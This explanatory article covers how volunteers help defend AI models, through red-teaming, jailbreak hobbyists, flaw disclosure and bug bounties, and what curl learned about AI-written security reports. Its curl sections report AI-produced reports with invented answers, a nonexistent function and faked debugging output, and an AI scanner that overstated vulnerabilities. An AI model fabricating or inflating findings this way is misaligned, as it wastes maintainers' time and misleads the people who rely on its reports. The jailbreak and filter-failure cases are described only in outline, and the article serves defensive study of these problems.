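# How volunteer communities can contribute reliably to AI model defense

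## What is AI model defense, and what can volunteers do for it?

AI model defense is the work of finding and fixing weaknesses in an AI model and in the protections around it. Companies that train large models employ staff and contract outside testers to do this, but volunteers do some of it too. A volunteer here is an outsider who is not employed or contracted to do the work, though they may receive a prize or payment afterward. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, users filled Twitter and Reddit with screenshots of the model breaking its own rules. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) reports that the developers were soon using collections of such examples kept by a few of the keenest users.

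Whether volunteers' help is worth having depends partly on how much work it takes to check. An outsider may catch something that the developer's own staff missed, but may also confidently report a problem that doesn't exist, and somebody has to read that report. The maintainers of curl, an open-source tool for transferring data, learned this when they received a flood of AI-written reports.

### What there is to defend

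A pharmacy chain might put a chatbot on its website using a model rented from an AI company. A filter, often a smaller model, checks what customers type and what the chatbot is about to answer, and blocks some of it. The model and filter are part of a product that also includes a login page and a link to prescription records. They rely on open-source code such as PyTorch and NumPy, which handles the arithmetic and which people outside both companies help to maintain.

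A weakness can be in any of these layers or in the connections between them. Inie and colleagues interviewed someone who knew of a website that wrote illustrated children's stories on request. A visitor had got it to display pictures of beheadings because of a fault in how the site passed visitors' text along. During a public test at the DEF CON hacking conference, McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues discovered that they had connected the filter to the model with a more permissive setting than they expected (*To Err is AI*, 2024). The layer matters because it determines who can fix the weakness. Maintainers patch code and product teams change settings, but fixing a fault in the model itself may require retraining it.

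A safeguard is a measure that limits harmful use of a model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) sorts safeguards by when they act. During training, developers teach a model to refuse certain requests. In the finished product, filters catch harmful outputs, and after release, tools such as watermarks help to trace what the model produced. If the pharmacy's chatbot refuses to give a recipe for methamphetamine, that refusal is a safeguard, and a filter that looks for the same request is another. Developers combine safeguards because each one sometimes fails. Developers' own figures for models released between April 2024 and July 2025 show that prompt injection, meaning the use of inputs designed to get round safeguards, succeeded about half the time when attackers had ten tries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still described the success rate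 of such attacks as falling but relatively high.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. The customer who gets the chatbot to reveal the recipe has jailbroken it.

Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail, as an attacker or a careless user might. The term comes from war games, in which a red team plays the enemy and a blue team defends. The glossary entry *Red Team Blue Team Approach* from NIST, the US standards agency, defines a red team as a group authorised to imitate an attacker. The term is used more loosely in AI, and many people who call themselves red-teamers have no authorisation. Ten nurses who spend an afternoon trying to get dangerous dosage advice out of the pharmacy's chatbot are red-teaming it. Blue-teaming means building, testing and maintaining defences. A colleague who adds the nurses' successful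 attempts to the filter's training data, then runs them again on every new version, is blue-teaming.

In software security, a vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit. If an error in a file-loading routine lets a doctored file run commands on the pharmacy's server, that error is a vulnerability, and the remedy is a patch. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point to reports of such vulnerabilities in NumPy, PyTorch and TensorFlow. They argue, though, that the term does not cover much of what goes wrong with models, and they propose the term "flaw" for model behaviour outside the developer's stated intent and scope, whether or not there is an attacker. Developers state that intent and scope in a model card, a document that describes what a model is for, how it performs and where it falls short. Suppose the developer of the pharmacy's model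 states in its card that it answers medical questions as well in Spanish as in English, but a tester finds the Spanish answers wrong three times as often. The model then has a flaw, even though nobody attacked it.

One wrong answer usually isn't a flaw, since people expect a statistical system to make mistakes. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. A report that it missed one email is of little use, and even thousands of missed emails may call only for more training data, but a report of an easy way to get email past the filter is useful. Some failures are so grave that a single instance counts as a flaw. Each case needs its own judgement, so reporters and developers can easily disagree.

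Some developers run a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting problems. The pharmacy might offer $500 per valid report, perhaps through a platform such as Bugcrowd, which runs these programmes for many companies. Someone then has to triage the reports, which means sorting them by validity, severity and urgency. The server bug goes to an engineer within the hour, the Spanish answers go to the model's developer that week, and the screenshot of one rude reply can wait.

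### Who volunteers, and why

Many people try to get around chatbots' refusals. In the summer of 2024, Grosse and Ebert surveyed 906 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least weekly, for *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025). More than a quarter said they had tried to get output that the chatbot had refused to give. Their reasons split almost evenly between testing its limits (129 people), entertainment (121) and wanting the information (120), and some gave more than one. Grosse and Ebert wonder whether "jailbreaking" is the right word for most of this, which looks to them more like people exploring a new technology. Presumably very few of these people wrote to the developer about it.

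Contributors include hobbyist jailbreakers, who compare notes online, and security hackers, who take part in conference exercises for a day or two. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and three public events. It describes exercises that included community college students, local election officials, scientists, people with disabilities and neighbourhood organisations. Such people often know things that a security engineer doesn't. An election official, for example, can immediately see that a chatbot has the wrong rule on postal votes. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) divides participants in past exercises into expert red-teamers, domain experts and crowdworkers. These categories are based on skill and don't correspond to whether participants are paid. Open-source maintainers also contribute, although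 they seldom search for problems themselves. They maintain code that AI systems rely on and receive reports of problems from others.

The study by Inie, Stray and Derczynski looks most closely at motives. They interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, when formal red teams for language models barely existed. They started with the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each for more names. The group included professors, a penetration tester (someone who breaks into systems for a living, with permission), an artist, a game designer and a person who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Some worked at Microsoft or Google, and a few attacked models as part of their job, so not all were volunteers in the sense used here. Most attacked models in their own time.

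Their main motives were curiosity and fun. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one of them said. Another described sitting down with an idle question and getting stuck in trial and error for an hour or two. Many also worried about misinformation, automated hacking, or companies that overrated their own control, and they wanted the public to see how easily the protections failed. Outside rewards were secondary, though several people mentioned the social credit of a post that others admired, and one hoped to be hired to do this.

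Inie and colleagues define the activity partly by its lack of malice, but their study is weak evidence for that, as they partly acknowledge. They interviewed people who shared their work openly, and people are unlikely to admit to a crime in a recorded interview. The sample is also heavily male; the researchers approached twelve people who were not men, and four agreed to talk. One early interviewee then joined the team that coded the transcripts. The study is a good guide to what motivates people like those interviewed, but it doesn't show how common each motive is, because the researchers chose vague words such as "most" and "many" over exact counts. The data are also old, although the study appeared in a journal only in January 2025.

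The later paper *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) adds motives closer to repair. The researchers interviewed gave several reasons for studying red-teaming, including gaps in the technical literature, the influence of their organisations and a wish to make models safer after testing. One emphasised fixing the problems red-teaming finds. Because the interviewees study red-teaming, their answers may not apply to hobbyists.

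Motives matter to organisers because they affect what a contributor counts as success. In the 2023 study, the professionals were looking for ways a model fails, while the hobbyists often wanted to get it to obey and were done once it did. People may also join a bounty programme for reasons other than red-teaming. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which tested a filter by giving outside red-teamers access to the model behind it, therefore counted queries only from users who had more than 5% of their requests refused by the filter.

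### The jobs open to them

Finding flaws is the job that attracts people, and it requires the least preparation because anyone who can write a sentence can try. Inie and colleagues cite a study of 92 participants by Yu and colleagues in which people with no special training jailbroke language models, though those who rated their own knowledge higher tended to do better.

The next job is to reproduce failures that others have found by running the same input many times, including on other versions of the model, and recording how often it fails. This is duller than finding failures, and the 2023 interviews suggest that it doesn't come naturally to people who enjoy finding them. Most of the interviewees had no system for recording their prompts or the model's answers. They kept loose notes and screenshots, and many said they ought to do better.

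Someone then has to judge the reports. This is separate from finding flaws and requires different knowledge, especially of what the developer has promised. At the DEF CON test, volunteers from the AI Village, a community of hackers interested in machine learning, helped the researchers who ruled on the submissions. Other volunteers keep catalogues. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a nonprofit, maintains a public database of AI vulnerabilities and incidents, and the security community OWASP chose its list of the ten main risks in language-model applications through open discussion.

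Contributors can do two other blue-teaming jobs. The first is to turn a known failure into an automated test, so that a developer notices if it returns. The open-source tool garak runs a structured set of attacks on a model for this purpose. The second is to build a filter or improve a published one, such as WildGuard, the filter in the DEF CON test.

Singh and colleagues complain that public red-teaming comes too late, because it lets people evaluate systems that a company has already built but gives them no say in systems still under development. They also think that typing prompts is too narrow a method, since many failures start in the organisation that built the model or in the setting where people use it. Their criticism seems right for the events they watched, but it applies less to open-source projects, where an outsider can propose a change to the code.

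### What makes a contribution reliable

A contribution is reliable if it is true, it is new, someone else can reproduce it, whoever must fix the problem can use it, and the contributor did no harm in making it. These five criteria apply to filters and test code as well as to reports.

Claims about a model are harder to verify than claims about ordinary software, because people can use real outputs to support a false claim. One interviewee in the 2023 study described people who generate a hundred answers to a single prompt, get twelve toxic ones and announce that the model is 12% toxic. Those answers only show how the model responds to that prompt, which the tester may have picked because it gave bad results.

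Reports are tested for newness because the fortieth report of the same jailbreak takes about as long to read as the first. Volunteers can fail this test through no fault of their own, because without a public catalogue of known flaws they often can't tell what the developer already knows. Software has such a catalogue, the CVE list, which reporters can search before they submit a vulnerability. In 2024, Cattell and colleagues found no agreed way to classify the harms that models cause, and they proposed a similar catalogue for model flaws.

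To reproduce a failure, a reviewer needs a reproducer, which is data or code that makes the failure happen again. For a program crash, one file may be enough. Chatbot failures are harder to reproduce because chatbots can give different answers to the same question. Companies also change the model behind a website without showing users a version number, and after a repair the original failure no longer occurs. A reporter therefore needs to record the exact input, the date, the model, and how many of the total tries failed.

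A report is usable if it reaches someone who can act on it and gives them enough information to do so. The pharmacy can't retrain a model that it rents, so a report about the Spanish answers is most useful to the company that trained the model. A volunteer's filter is no use to the pharmacy if it blocks half of the ordinary questions about cold medicine, even if it stops every request for the methamphetamine recipe.

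The last test concerns the contributor's conduct. Someone who suspects that the chatbot leaks prescription records can check with two accounts of their own, without opening a stranger's. Deciding whether to publish is harder. One of the 2023 interviewees drew a complaint for spreading jailbreaks by writing about them. Yet Inie and colleagues found that many of the techniques they recorded soon stopped working on the most popular models, and they credit this partly to the community's openness, which let developers see what to fix. The details a reviewer needs to repeat a jailbreak also let anyone else repeat it. A reporter who sends them first to the people who can fix the problem keeps the report reproducible without giving everyone the method, but users and other developers hear about the problem later.

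## What made volunteer security work useful before AI?

Outsiders were reporting security problems to software companies long before chatbots existed. Netscape, which made an early web browser, started the first bug bounty in 1995. Researchers have since measured who does this kind of work, what they find and how often they are wrong. Volunteers have done very different jobs. On bounty platforms they look for weaknesses, and on PhishTank, a website that lists online scams, they vote on whether other people's reports are right. In 2008 and 2009, individual researchers worked with companies to contain Conficker, a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) that infected millions of machines.

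### Bug bounties

HackerOne, a US company, hosts bounty programmes for organisations. Each organisation decides whether to take part, what outsiders may test and whether to publish the reports. On Wooyun, a Chinese site that opened in 2010, anyone could report a weakness in almost any website. Wooyun made the report public if the website's owner didn't deal with it within 45 days. *An Empirical Study of Web Vulnerability Discovery Ecosystems* (Zhao, Grossklags and Liu, 2015) compared the two using public data. HackerOne had 99 organisations with public programmes, mostly IT companies. According to Penn State's *IST researchers aim to help companies fortify cyber defenses*, Wooyun covered about 70 times as many, including government sites and financial institutions.

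Grossklags told a US Federal Trade Commission conference in 2016 that 44% of the weaknesses volunteers found on Wooyun were high-severity. But the websites' owners never dealt with a quarter of the reports, and small sites did worst. Organisations on HackerOne had chosen to receive reports, and they typically replied within four and a half hours and dealt with most reports within 30 days. An ignored report on Wooyun could do harm, because it became public after 45 days and attackers could read it too. Zhao thought the publicity might eventually force owners to act. *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities* (2018) describes a similar problem at another platform, Open Bug Bounty, which evaluated new reports exceptionally fast while the websites took a long time to patch.

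Zhao and his co-authors found that an extra $100 in a programme's average bounty was associated with about three more reports, after allowing for the programme's popularity and how busy the platform was. Yet about 20% of contributions on HackerOne went to programmes that paid nothing. *Making Markets for Information Security* (2022) has later figures for 124,172 publicly listed HackerOne reports from January 2014 to November 2021. About 19% show a cash payment, for a total of just over $25 million. The true share is probably higher, since some organisations keep their payments private.

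Over time, reports fell for most of the busier HackerOne programmes and rose for most of the busier Wooyun sites. Grossklags took the decline on HackerOne as a sign that the companies' security was improving. That may be right, but reports also fall when people stop looking for vulnerabilities.

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied the rewards and dates from 35 public HackerOne bug bounty programmes up to February 2016. The title refers to the programmer Eric Raymond's argument that if enough people examine a piece of software, every bug will be easy for somebody. The number of bugs found rose with the number of hunters raised to the power 1.10, so in a programme with twice as many hunters, about 2.1 times as many bugs were found. Part of this relationship may exist because programmes with many easy bugs attract more hunters.

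Individual bug hunters soon ran into falling returns within a programme. Maillart and colleagues estimated the chance that a hunter reaches their *k*th bug in a programme, and multiplied it by the total reward earned by then to get the expected payoff. The chance scaled as *k* to the power −1.85 and the reward as *k* to the power 1.40, so a hunter was about 70 times less likely to reach a tenth bug than a first, for a total reward about 25 times as large. The expected payoff at the tenth bug was therefore about a third of the payoff at the first. Hunters had reason to switch programmes, because the expected payoff rose by about half between the first bug and the tenth when each hunter's bugs were counted across all programmes.

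The typical bug bounty programme had a burst of finds within weeks of its launch and then declined slowly. By the tenth week, the rate of finds was about 40% of the first week's, though Twitter's programme held nearly steady. In the study's simplest statistical model, each new programme launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports at each existing one. So at least some of the decline that Grossklags described probably came from hunters leaving for newer programmes, but report counts can't show how much.

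Maillart and colleagues explain the pattern by differences between people. Each hunter has particular skills and habits, finds the bugs those happen to expose, and then has little left to try. Someone who knows login pages well might find two faults in the pharmacy's and then get stuck, while the next person finds a third by uploading a strange file. They therefore advise organisers to spend money on recruiting new people before rewarding past success to keep existing hunters. They also advise telling hunters about major new releases, which contain new code to search, and temporarily cutting rewards when staff can't keep up. They criticise Uber for using its bounty programme to pick people to hire, because this might put off hunters who don't want a job.

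The case for newcomers is good but incomplete. Maillart and colleagues had no data on the hours hunters spent, so they couldn't distinguish a hunter who had run out of ideas from one who left for better pay. An organiser could keep only the second kind by paying more. They also counted only reports that earned a reward, so the data leave out newcomers' bad reports, which somebody had to read.

Other evidence suggests that occasional contributors matter as well as the most productive ones. *An exploratory study of white hat behaviors in a web vulnerability disclosure program* (Zhao, Grossklags and Chen, 2014) examined 3,254 contributors to Wooyun who had submitted 16,446 reports, about five each. It concluded, according to Campus Technology's *Research Examines Role of White Hat Hacker Community* (2015), that the community as a whole mattered more than a few experts. However, in bounty data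 described in Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019), most participants sold one or two bugs, while the top 1% on HackerOne, only six people, averaged 27 each.

It is harder to say how much safer this made anyone. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) point out that a company's own staff would have found some of the reported vulnerabilities before attackers did anyway. Reporting those adds little, however severe they are. HackerOne, which sells bounty programmes, worked with MIT and Harvard researchers to model the market for undisclosed vulnerabilities. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* concludes that bounties help most with less mature software, and that rewarding people for better tools for finding vulnerabilities is a more efficient way to deplete attackers' reserves of them.

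### Voting on scams at PhishTank

A phishing site imitates a bank or a shop to steal people's passwords. Anyone can send PhishTank the address of a suspected phishing site. Registered users then vote on whether it is one, and PhishTank hides the running tally from people who haven't voted so that early votes don't sway later ones. Once enough users have voted, PhishTank publishes the verdict and passes confirmed addresses to tools that protect users.

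*Evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Phishing Websites* (Moore and Clayton, 2008) examined 200,908 addresses that 3,798 PhishTank users had submitted or voted on between February and September 2007. A few users made most of the submissions and votes. Two anti-phishing organisations supplied 62% of the addresses by passing on their own unverified lists, and PhishTank's 25 moderators, many of them chosen from its most active voters, cast 74% of the votes.

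PhishTank's voters rejected only 3% of submissions, but people who submitted a single address were wrong 44% of the time, against 1.2% for the most active submitters. Users with fewer than 100 submissions made 60% of the mistakes while supplying less than 7% of the addresses. Moore and Clayton calculated that if PhishTank ignored everyone with more than 5% of their submissions rejected, it would lose 44% of its submitters and 8,433 genuine phishing addresses, about 5% of the total. A simple limit on the number of mistakes would have removed the site's most active submitter, who also had the most rejections, 578.

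PhishTank's voters made few known mistakes. Moore and Clayton found 42 verdicts that PhishTank later reversed. In 39 of these, voters had labelled legitimate sites, including eBay's, as phishing. Twelve of the 42 had been unanimous. The real number of errors must be higher, because PhishTank reversed a verdict only if somebody disputed it, and it kept no public record of the change.

Unanimous errors suggest that voters weren't judging independently, or at least that the same things fooled them. For example, an unfamiliar credit union with an odd web address looks suspicious to almost everybody. Moore and Clayton picked out 161 users who mostly voted in disputed cases and found that they had voted on the same addresses nearly 90 times as often as chance would predict. This overstates the effect, since only about 3% of cases were disputed and the votes of people who focused on them were bound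 to overlap. Ten votes from people who share a misunderstanding are much weaker evidence than ten independent votes.

PhishTank's greatest weakness was that it confirmed sites slowly. Moore and Clayton compared its list with that of a company whose employees checked the sites. Over four weeks in the summer of 2007, excluding one criminal gang's sites, PhishTank listed 8,296 distinct phishing sites and the company listed 8,730. Each list had thousands of sites missing from the other, so the volunteers' work added coverage. For sites on both lists, PhishTank received the address about 11 minutes earlier on average. But the company confirmed a site 8 seconds after receiving it, while PhishTank's voters took about 16 hours longer. Phishing sites keep doing harm until somebody blocks them or takes them down, so this delay wasted most of the volunteers' head start.

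Much of the voting was also unnecessary. A gang known as rock-phish sent out a slightly different web address with each email, and PhishTank treated every one as a new case. Its users cast 550,851 votes, more than 60% of the total, on addresses at just 3,260 of the gang's domains. PhishTank could have grouped the addresses by domain and asked for one decision per domain.

These duplicates also made the voting easier to rig. A phisher might want to clear their own site, or to discredit PhishTank by getting real banks onto the list. PhishTank gave more weight to users with a good record, but 97% of submissions were real phishing sites, so a user could build a good record by voting "yes" to everything without looking. Limiting the number of votes per person would have restricted the best volunteers, and an attacker could get around the limit by registering under many names. Moore and Clayton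 described how votes could be rigged but didn't report any actual rigging. They advised PhishTank to let only the moderators vote if it ever suspected an attack. They also recommended that crowd systems avoid questions with easily guessed answers, which are a problem for any reputation system that rewards agreement with the majority.

### The Conficker Working Group

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and spread between Windows computers. *Conficker Group Offers Roadmap For Stopping Worm* (Schwartz, 2011) reports that, by some estimates, it infected 15 million of them at its peak. Infected machines can form a botnet, a network that one person controls remotely. Machines infected with Conficker checked a changing list of internet domains for instructions, so its author only had to register one of those domains and post instructions there.

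Defenders who analysed the Conficker worm could work out in advance which domains it would contact. The Honeynet Project's *KYE Conficker*, for example, examined which existing websites might share a name with the domains that a new version would contact in April 2009. If defenders blocked the domains first, the worm's author couldn't use them. No single company could do this, because many organisations manage the internet's domains, including separate ones for individual countries. Security companies, domain managers and individual researchers formed a coalition that became the Conficker Working Group. Many members' employers had a stake in the outcome, so this was only partly a volunteer effort in the sense used here.

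The US Department of Homeland Security later paid for an outside account, the Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011). Its main finding was that the working group had kept the worm's author from taking control of the botnet. *Headless Conficker worm lives in computers* (Chapman, 2011) reports that nearly everyone interviewed agreed on this. The interviewees included members of the working group, who had reason to think well of it, and nobody knows what the author would otherwise have done with the machines. But the working group set out to block the author's commands, and the botnet never became the threat to critical infrastructure that people had feared.

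The group's biggest failure was that it couldn't clean the infected computers. Millions still carried the worm when the account came out in January 2011, according to Dark Reading's *Combating Conficker* (2011). iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures* reports that the group never established who was behind it. The worm's author also adapted, releasing a more aggressive version that ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, dates to February and March 2009 in its *Conficker Summary and Review*. Computers infected with that version could pass data directly to one another, which blocking domains didn't prevent.

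ICANN lists trust as a critical element in the group's success. This makes sense, because a list of the domains that the worm would contact the next week was useful to defenders but could also have helped a rival criminal choose which domains to register. Domain managers also had to block names at the request of somebody outside their own organisation. An open website like PhishTank would have been a poor place to share such lists or make such requests.

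### Checking, acting and who did the work

Some claims took much more work to check than others. Anyone with a copy of Conficker and the skill to read it could compute the same list of domains. A trained employee could recognise a phishing site in seconds, and PhishTank took hours only because it had to wait for several volunteers to vote. Bounty reports took the most work, since a reviewer must follow the hunter's steps and decide whether the result endangers anyone. The confirmation rate, meaning the share of reports that reviewers accept as valid, could be low. HackerOne reported that 54% of submissions were invalid before it began trying to improve their quality in 2015. Companies could handle this when each report took its sender some effort to write, but reports to curl later stopped requiring that effort.

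A few people did a much larger share of the good work on PhishTank than in the bounty programmes. Maillart and colleagues' fitted curve implies that about one in 43 hunters who reach a given number of bounties in a programme also reaches ten times that number. Moore and Clayton's curve implies about one in four for PhishTank's heavier submitters, which leaves far more room for a handful of people to dominate. A bounty programme could therefore lose its best hunter and carry on much as before, while PhishTank would have struggled without its moderators. The Conficker group was small from the start. Schwartz puts it at 15 people, though they depended on many more at the organisations that blocked the domains.

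This favours letting anyone look for problems and leaving the verdicts to a few people with good track records. Newcomers find things that experts miss, and a wrong report does limited harm if someone competent reads it before anybody acts on it. PhishTank had the crowd judge reports too, which delayed the verdict on a typical site by most of a day.

The efforts also differed in whether a correct verdict reached someone who could act on it. HackerOne's clients had agreed to receive reports and had staff to fix what hunters found, whereas many of the small websites reported on Wooyun had neither asked for reports nor prepared for them. PhishTank could help people without the cooperation of a site's operator, because protective tools could block the address. The Conficker group succeeded with the domains because their managers cooperated, but it could not clean the infected computers, which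 belonged to millions of strangers.

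## What happened when AI made security reports cheap to write?

Language models removed most of the effort of writing a security report. The effects are unusually well documented at curl, because its founder, Daniel Stenberg, published the figures as they changed. Curl runs in phones, cars, televisions and online services, and Stenberg, in *The pressure*, puts the number of installations at perhaps 30 billion. A serious vulnerability could hurt almost anyone, so the maintainers put security reports ahead of their other work.

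### The bounty and the first AI-written reports

The curl project began paying for security reports in April 2019, through HackerOne. Rewards ranged from $500 for a minor vulnerability to $10,000 for a critical one, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), an account of a talk by Stenberg. By the start of 2024, the project had received 415 reports. The maintainers confirmed 64 of them (15%) as vulnerabilities, and 77 more described ordinary bugs. The other two thirds were worthless, but Stenberg didn't much mind because most of them were easy to spot.

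A report that arrived on December 28, 2023 was harder to spot as false. It described a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes data past the end of the memory set aside for it. The English was good, the report included a proposed fix, and the sender had a decent reputation score on HackerOne. Stenberg read the code three times in 19 minutes without finding the error, then asked the sender where it was. The sender's answers were invented too, and Stenberg closed the report that afternoon. He suspected that a language model had written the answers but couldn't be sure.

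Seven experienced maintainers judge the reports. They answer most within an hour, then spend hours to days examining the claim and testing any code that came with it (Stenberg, 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*). If they confirm the claim, they agree on a severity with the reporter and write a patch and a public advisory explaining the problem.

False claims take up the same people's time. Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, estimated that each report took three or four members of the curl team half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. Eight such reports had come in the week before. Some maintainers had only about three hours a week for the project.

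By early July 2025, only about 5% of that year's reports had been confirmed as real vulnerabilities. Stenberg classed about 20% as "AI slop", meaning AI-written reports of problems that don't exist. If a fifth of the reports had been worthless and the rest as good as before, the confirmation rate would have fallen from its earlier 15% to only 12%, so the other reports must have become worse too. Stenberg suggests that AI had also misled many of those reporters, though less visibly, and that earlier bounty hunters may already have found the easy bugs. His figures don't show how much each factor contributed.

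### Failed filters and the end of payment

Stenberg first tried to make reporters declare whether they had used AI. Three or four did, and then people stopped admitting it. Bans did little because a banned reporter could open a new account the next day. Publicly shaming people who sent slop helped somewhat, but not enough. HackerOne lowers a reporter's reputation score when a project rejects a report as not applicable, which only worries people with a score worth keeping.

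Reports could also include fake evidence, so a demonstration helps only if a reviewer runs it. In May 2025 someone reported an attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, a web protocol, and attached a demonstration and the output of a debugging tool. Brockmeier recounts that the report named a function that didn't exist in curl, and that the debugging output was fake.

Several people suggested charging a small fee to submit a report, refundable if the report was good. Stenberg thought a fee would be hostile for an open project. It would also have required the project to handle international payments and disputes, and it might have kept out people with genuine findings.

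Instead, the project stopped paying for reports on January 31, 2026. By then, the bounty had paid just over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg was proud of that, but he thought money was a large part of the problem, since a reporter could send a baseless claim with almost no effort and might win thousands of dollars.

The comparisons available to Stenberg only partly support this. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, and found that their report numbers had stayed flat or fallen slightly while curl's rose sharply. So a bounty alone wasn't enough to cause a surge. It doesn't seem to have been necessary either, since a member of Stenberg's audience had seen reports rise by 600% at a project that had never paid for them. Payment may still have made things worse at curl, perhaps because the project is so well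 known.

When the payments ended, the project also moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Stenberg soon regretted the move. GitHub sent the full text of confidential reports by email, and the team could not publish invalid reports or discuss a report without the reporter seeing the discussion. On March 1 the project went back to HackerOne, but it still did not pay for reports.

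### Better reports, and far more of them

Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, wrote in April that slop was no longer a problem in the reports arriving after the return, and that the confirmation rate had recovered to 15 or 16%. More of the remaining reports described real bugs, too. But reports overall were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied "we changed nothing, the tooling changed" when someone on social media asked what the project had done to cause the change.

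The load kept growing through the spring. In his weekly email, *Daniel's week*, Stenberg wrote on April 18, 2026 that a new report was arriving every 20 hours on average. On May 18, he wrote that 18 had arrived within 24 hours, as many as the project had received in two months two years earlier.

The maintainers accepted no reports in July. They expected a backlog when they reopened, but only seven reports arrived in the first week, one of them valid, according to *Daniel's week* of August 8, 2026. Numbers were still low two weeks later, then climbed again. The version of curl released on October 14 fixed 24 vulnerabilities, a record for one release cycle, even though the team had cut that cycle from eight weeks to six. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) attributes the shorter cycle to one serious flaw, only the third since 2021 that the team had graded as high-severity.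 Later that month, about ten reports a day arrived for several days running, according to *Daniel's week* of October 24, 2026, and the team decided to start handling minor vulnerabilities in public.

Volunteers sent only some of these reports. Most of those waiting in early September came from Aisle, a security company, according to *Daniel's week* of September 5, 2026. The AI company Anthropic found the high-severity flaw. Stenberg doesn't say in his posts how many of the remaining reporters were hobbyists.

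By October every recent report involved AI to some extent. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, describes these reports as typically accurate. Many included a good reproducer, once one of the hardest parts of a reporter's job, but the reports were also repetitive and hundreds of lines long. Their main weakness was in judging whether a bug was a vulnerability and, if so, how severe it was. Stenberg adds that human reporters were never good at this either.

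A batch of findings from Anthropic shows how much depends on that judgement. In late October one of curl's maintainers signed the project up for OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic uses its AI to search important open-source software for vulnerabilities. On November 5 an automated email arrived with 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one graded medium and the rest low. Most came with reproducers, and many with suggested patches. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' initial verdicts:

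| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The patch suggested in the completely wrong finding would have created the vulnerability that the finding warned about. Yet 41 of the 45 findings (91%) identified something that needed fixing, although the scanner was right just 11% of the time about whether the problem was a vulnerability. The 11% figure slightly understates the scanner's accuracy, and isn't strictly comparable with the 15 or 16% from the spring, because the maintainers had recently raised their bar for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability.

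An earlier scan had a similar result. In May, curl's maintainers obtained a scan by Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. The scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but after several hours of checking, the maintainers agreed with only one. *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, a web page that collects reactions to the end of the bounty, quotes Stenberg's account of the scan.

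### Did ending payment make a difference?

The project stopped paying bounties in January and the slop was gone by spring, but ending the bounty may not have been the cause. The maintainers also changed the platform twice in the same few weeks, and the AI tools improved at about the same time.

| Period | Payment | Platform | Reports | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Yes | HackerOne | About 2 a week | 15–16% |
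| 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | 2 a week, rising to 3 or 4 | About 5% |
| February 2026 | No | GitHub | Fewer than before | No figure |
| March and April 2026 | No | HackerOne | About 8 a week | 15–16% |

Isolating the effect of payment would require two periods that differed only in payment. February differed from 2025 in both payment and platform, and the spring differed from 2025 in both payment and what the tools could do. There was never a month when people with the old tools reported to HackerOne without pay, or when people with the new tools could earn a bounty.

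On February 4, Stenberg posted that early data suggested the change might not make much difference. Within weeks, he announced the return to HackerOne and wrote that the number of reports had fallen substantially. He wondered whether the move to GitHub was partly responsible. People who send careless reports might not have found the new address yet.

There is stronger evidence that better tools caused the higher quality. Stenberg asked on the social network Mastodon whether other projects saw the same trend, and people from more than two dozen projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Django, said yes. Not all of them had ended a bounty in January. The poll was informal, though, and people who had noticed a change were probably the most likely to answer.

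The case shows that a project can receive many accurate reports without paying for them. Volume rose from a trickle in late August to ten reports a day in late October while the reward stayed at zero, so something other than money drove the increase. A bounty might still have brought in more reports, or a worse mix of them. The project might not have been able to keep its bounty for long anyway. SecurityWeek reported that the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that had paid curl's rewards for years, stopped accepting new reports in the spring because AI-assisted research had produced too many.

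### Google's pause

On October 1, 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of vulnerabilities in its open-source software, which includes the programming language Go and the web framework Angular. It had paid outsiders for such reports since 2022. Google attributed the pause to a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). It still accepts reports about weaknesses in how it builds and ships the software, and has promised an update in early 2027. Three weeks after the pause began, Stenberg wrote that curl had practically stopped receiving slop reports.

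Google had already tried asking for proof. *Google Has Shut Down Part of its Open Source Bounty Program* (Rudra, 2026) describes a March rule that required anyone reporting a memory error in the more important projects to reproduce it with OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service, or point to a patch that the project's maintainers had already accepted. In April, Google also stopped offering rewards or credit for vulnerabilities in its less important projects. Six months later, it closed the program to vulnerability reports for all of these projects.

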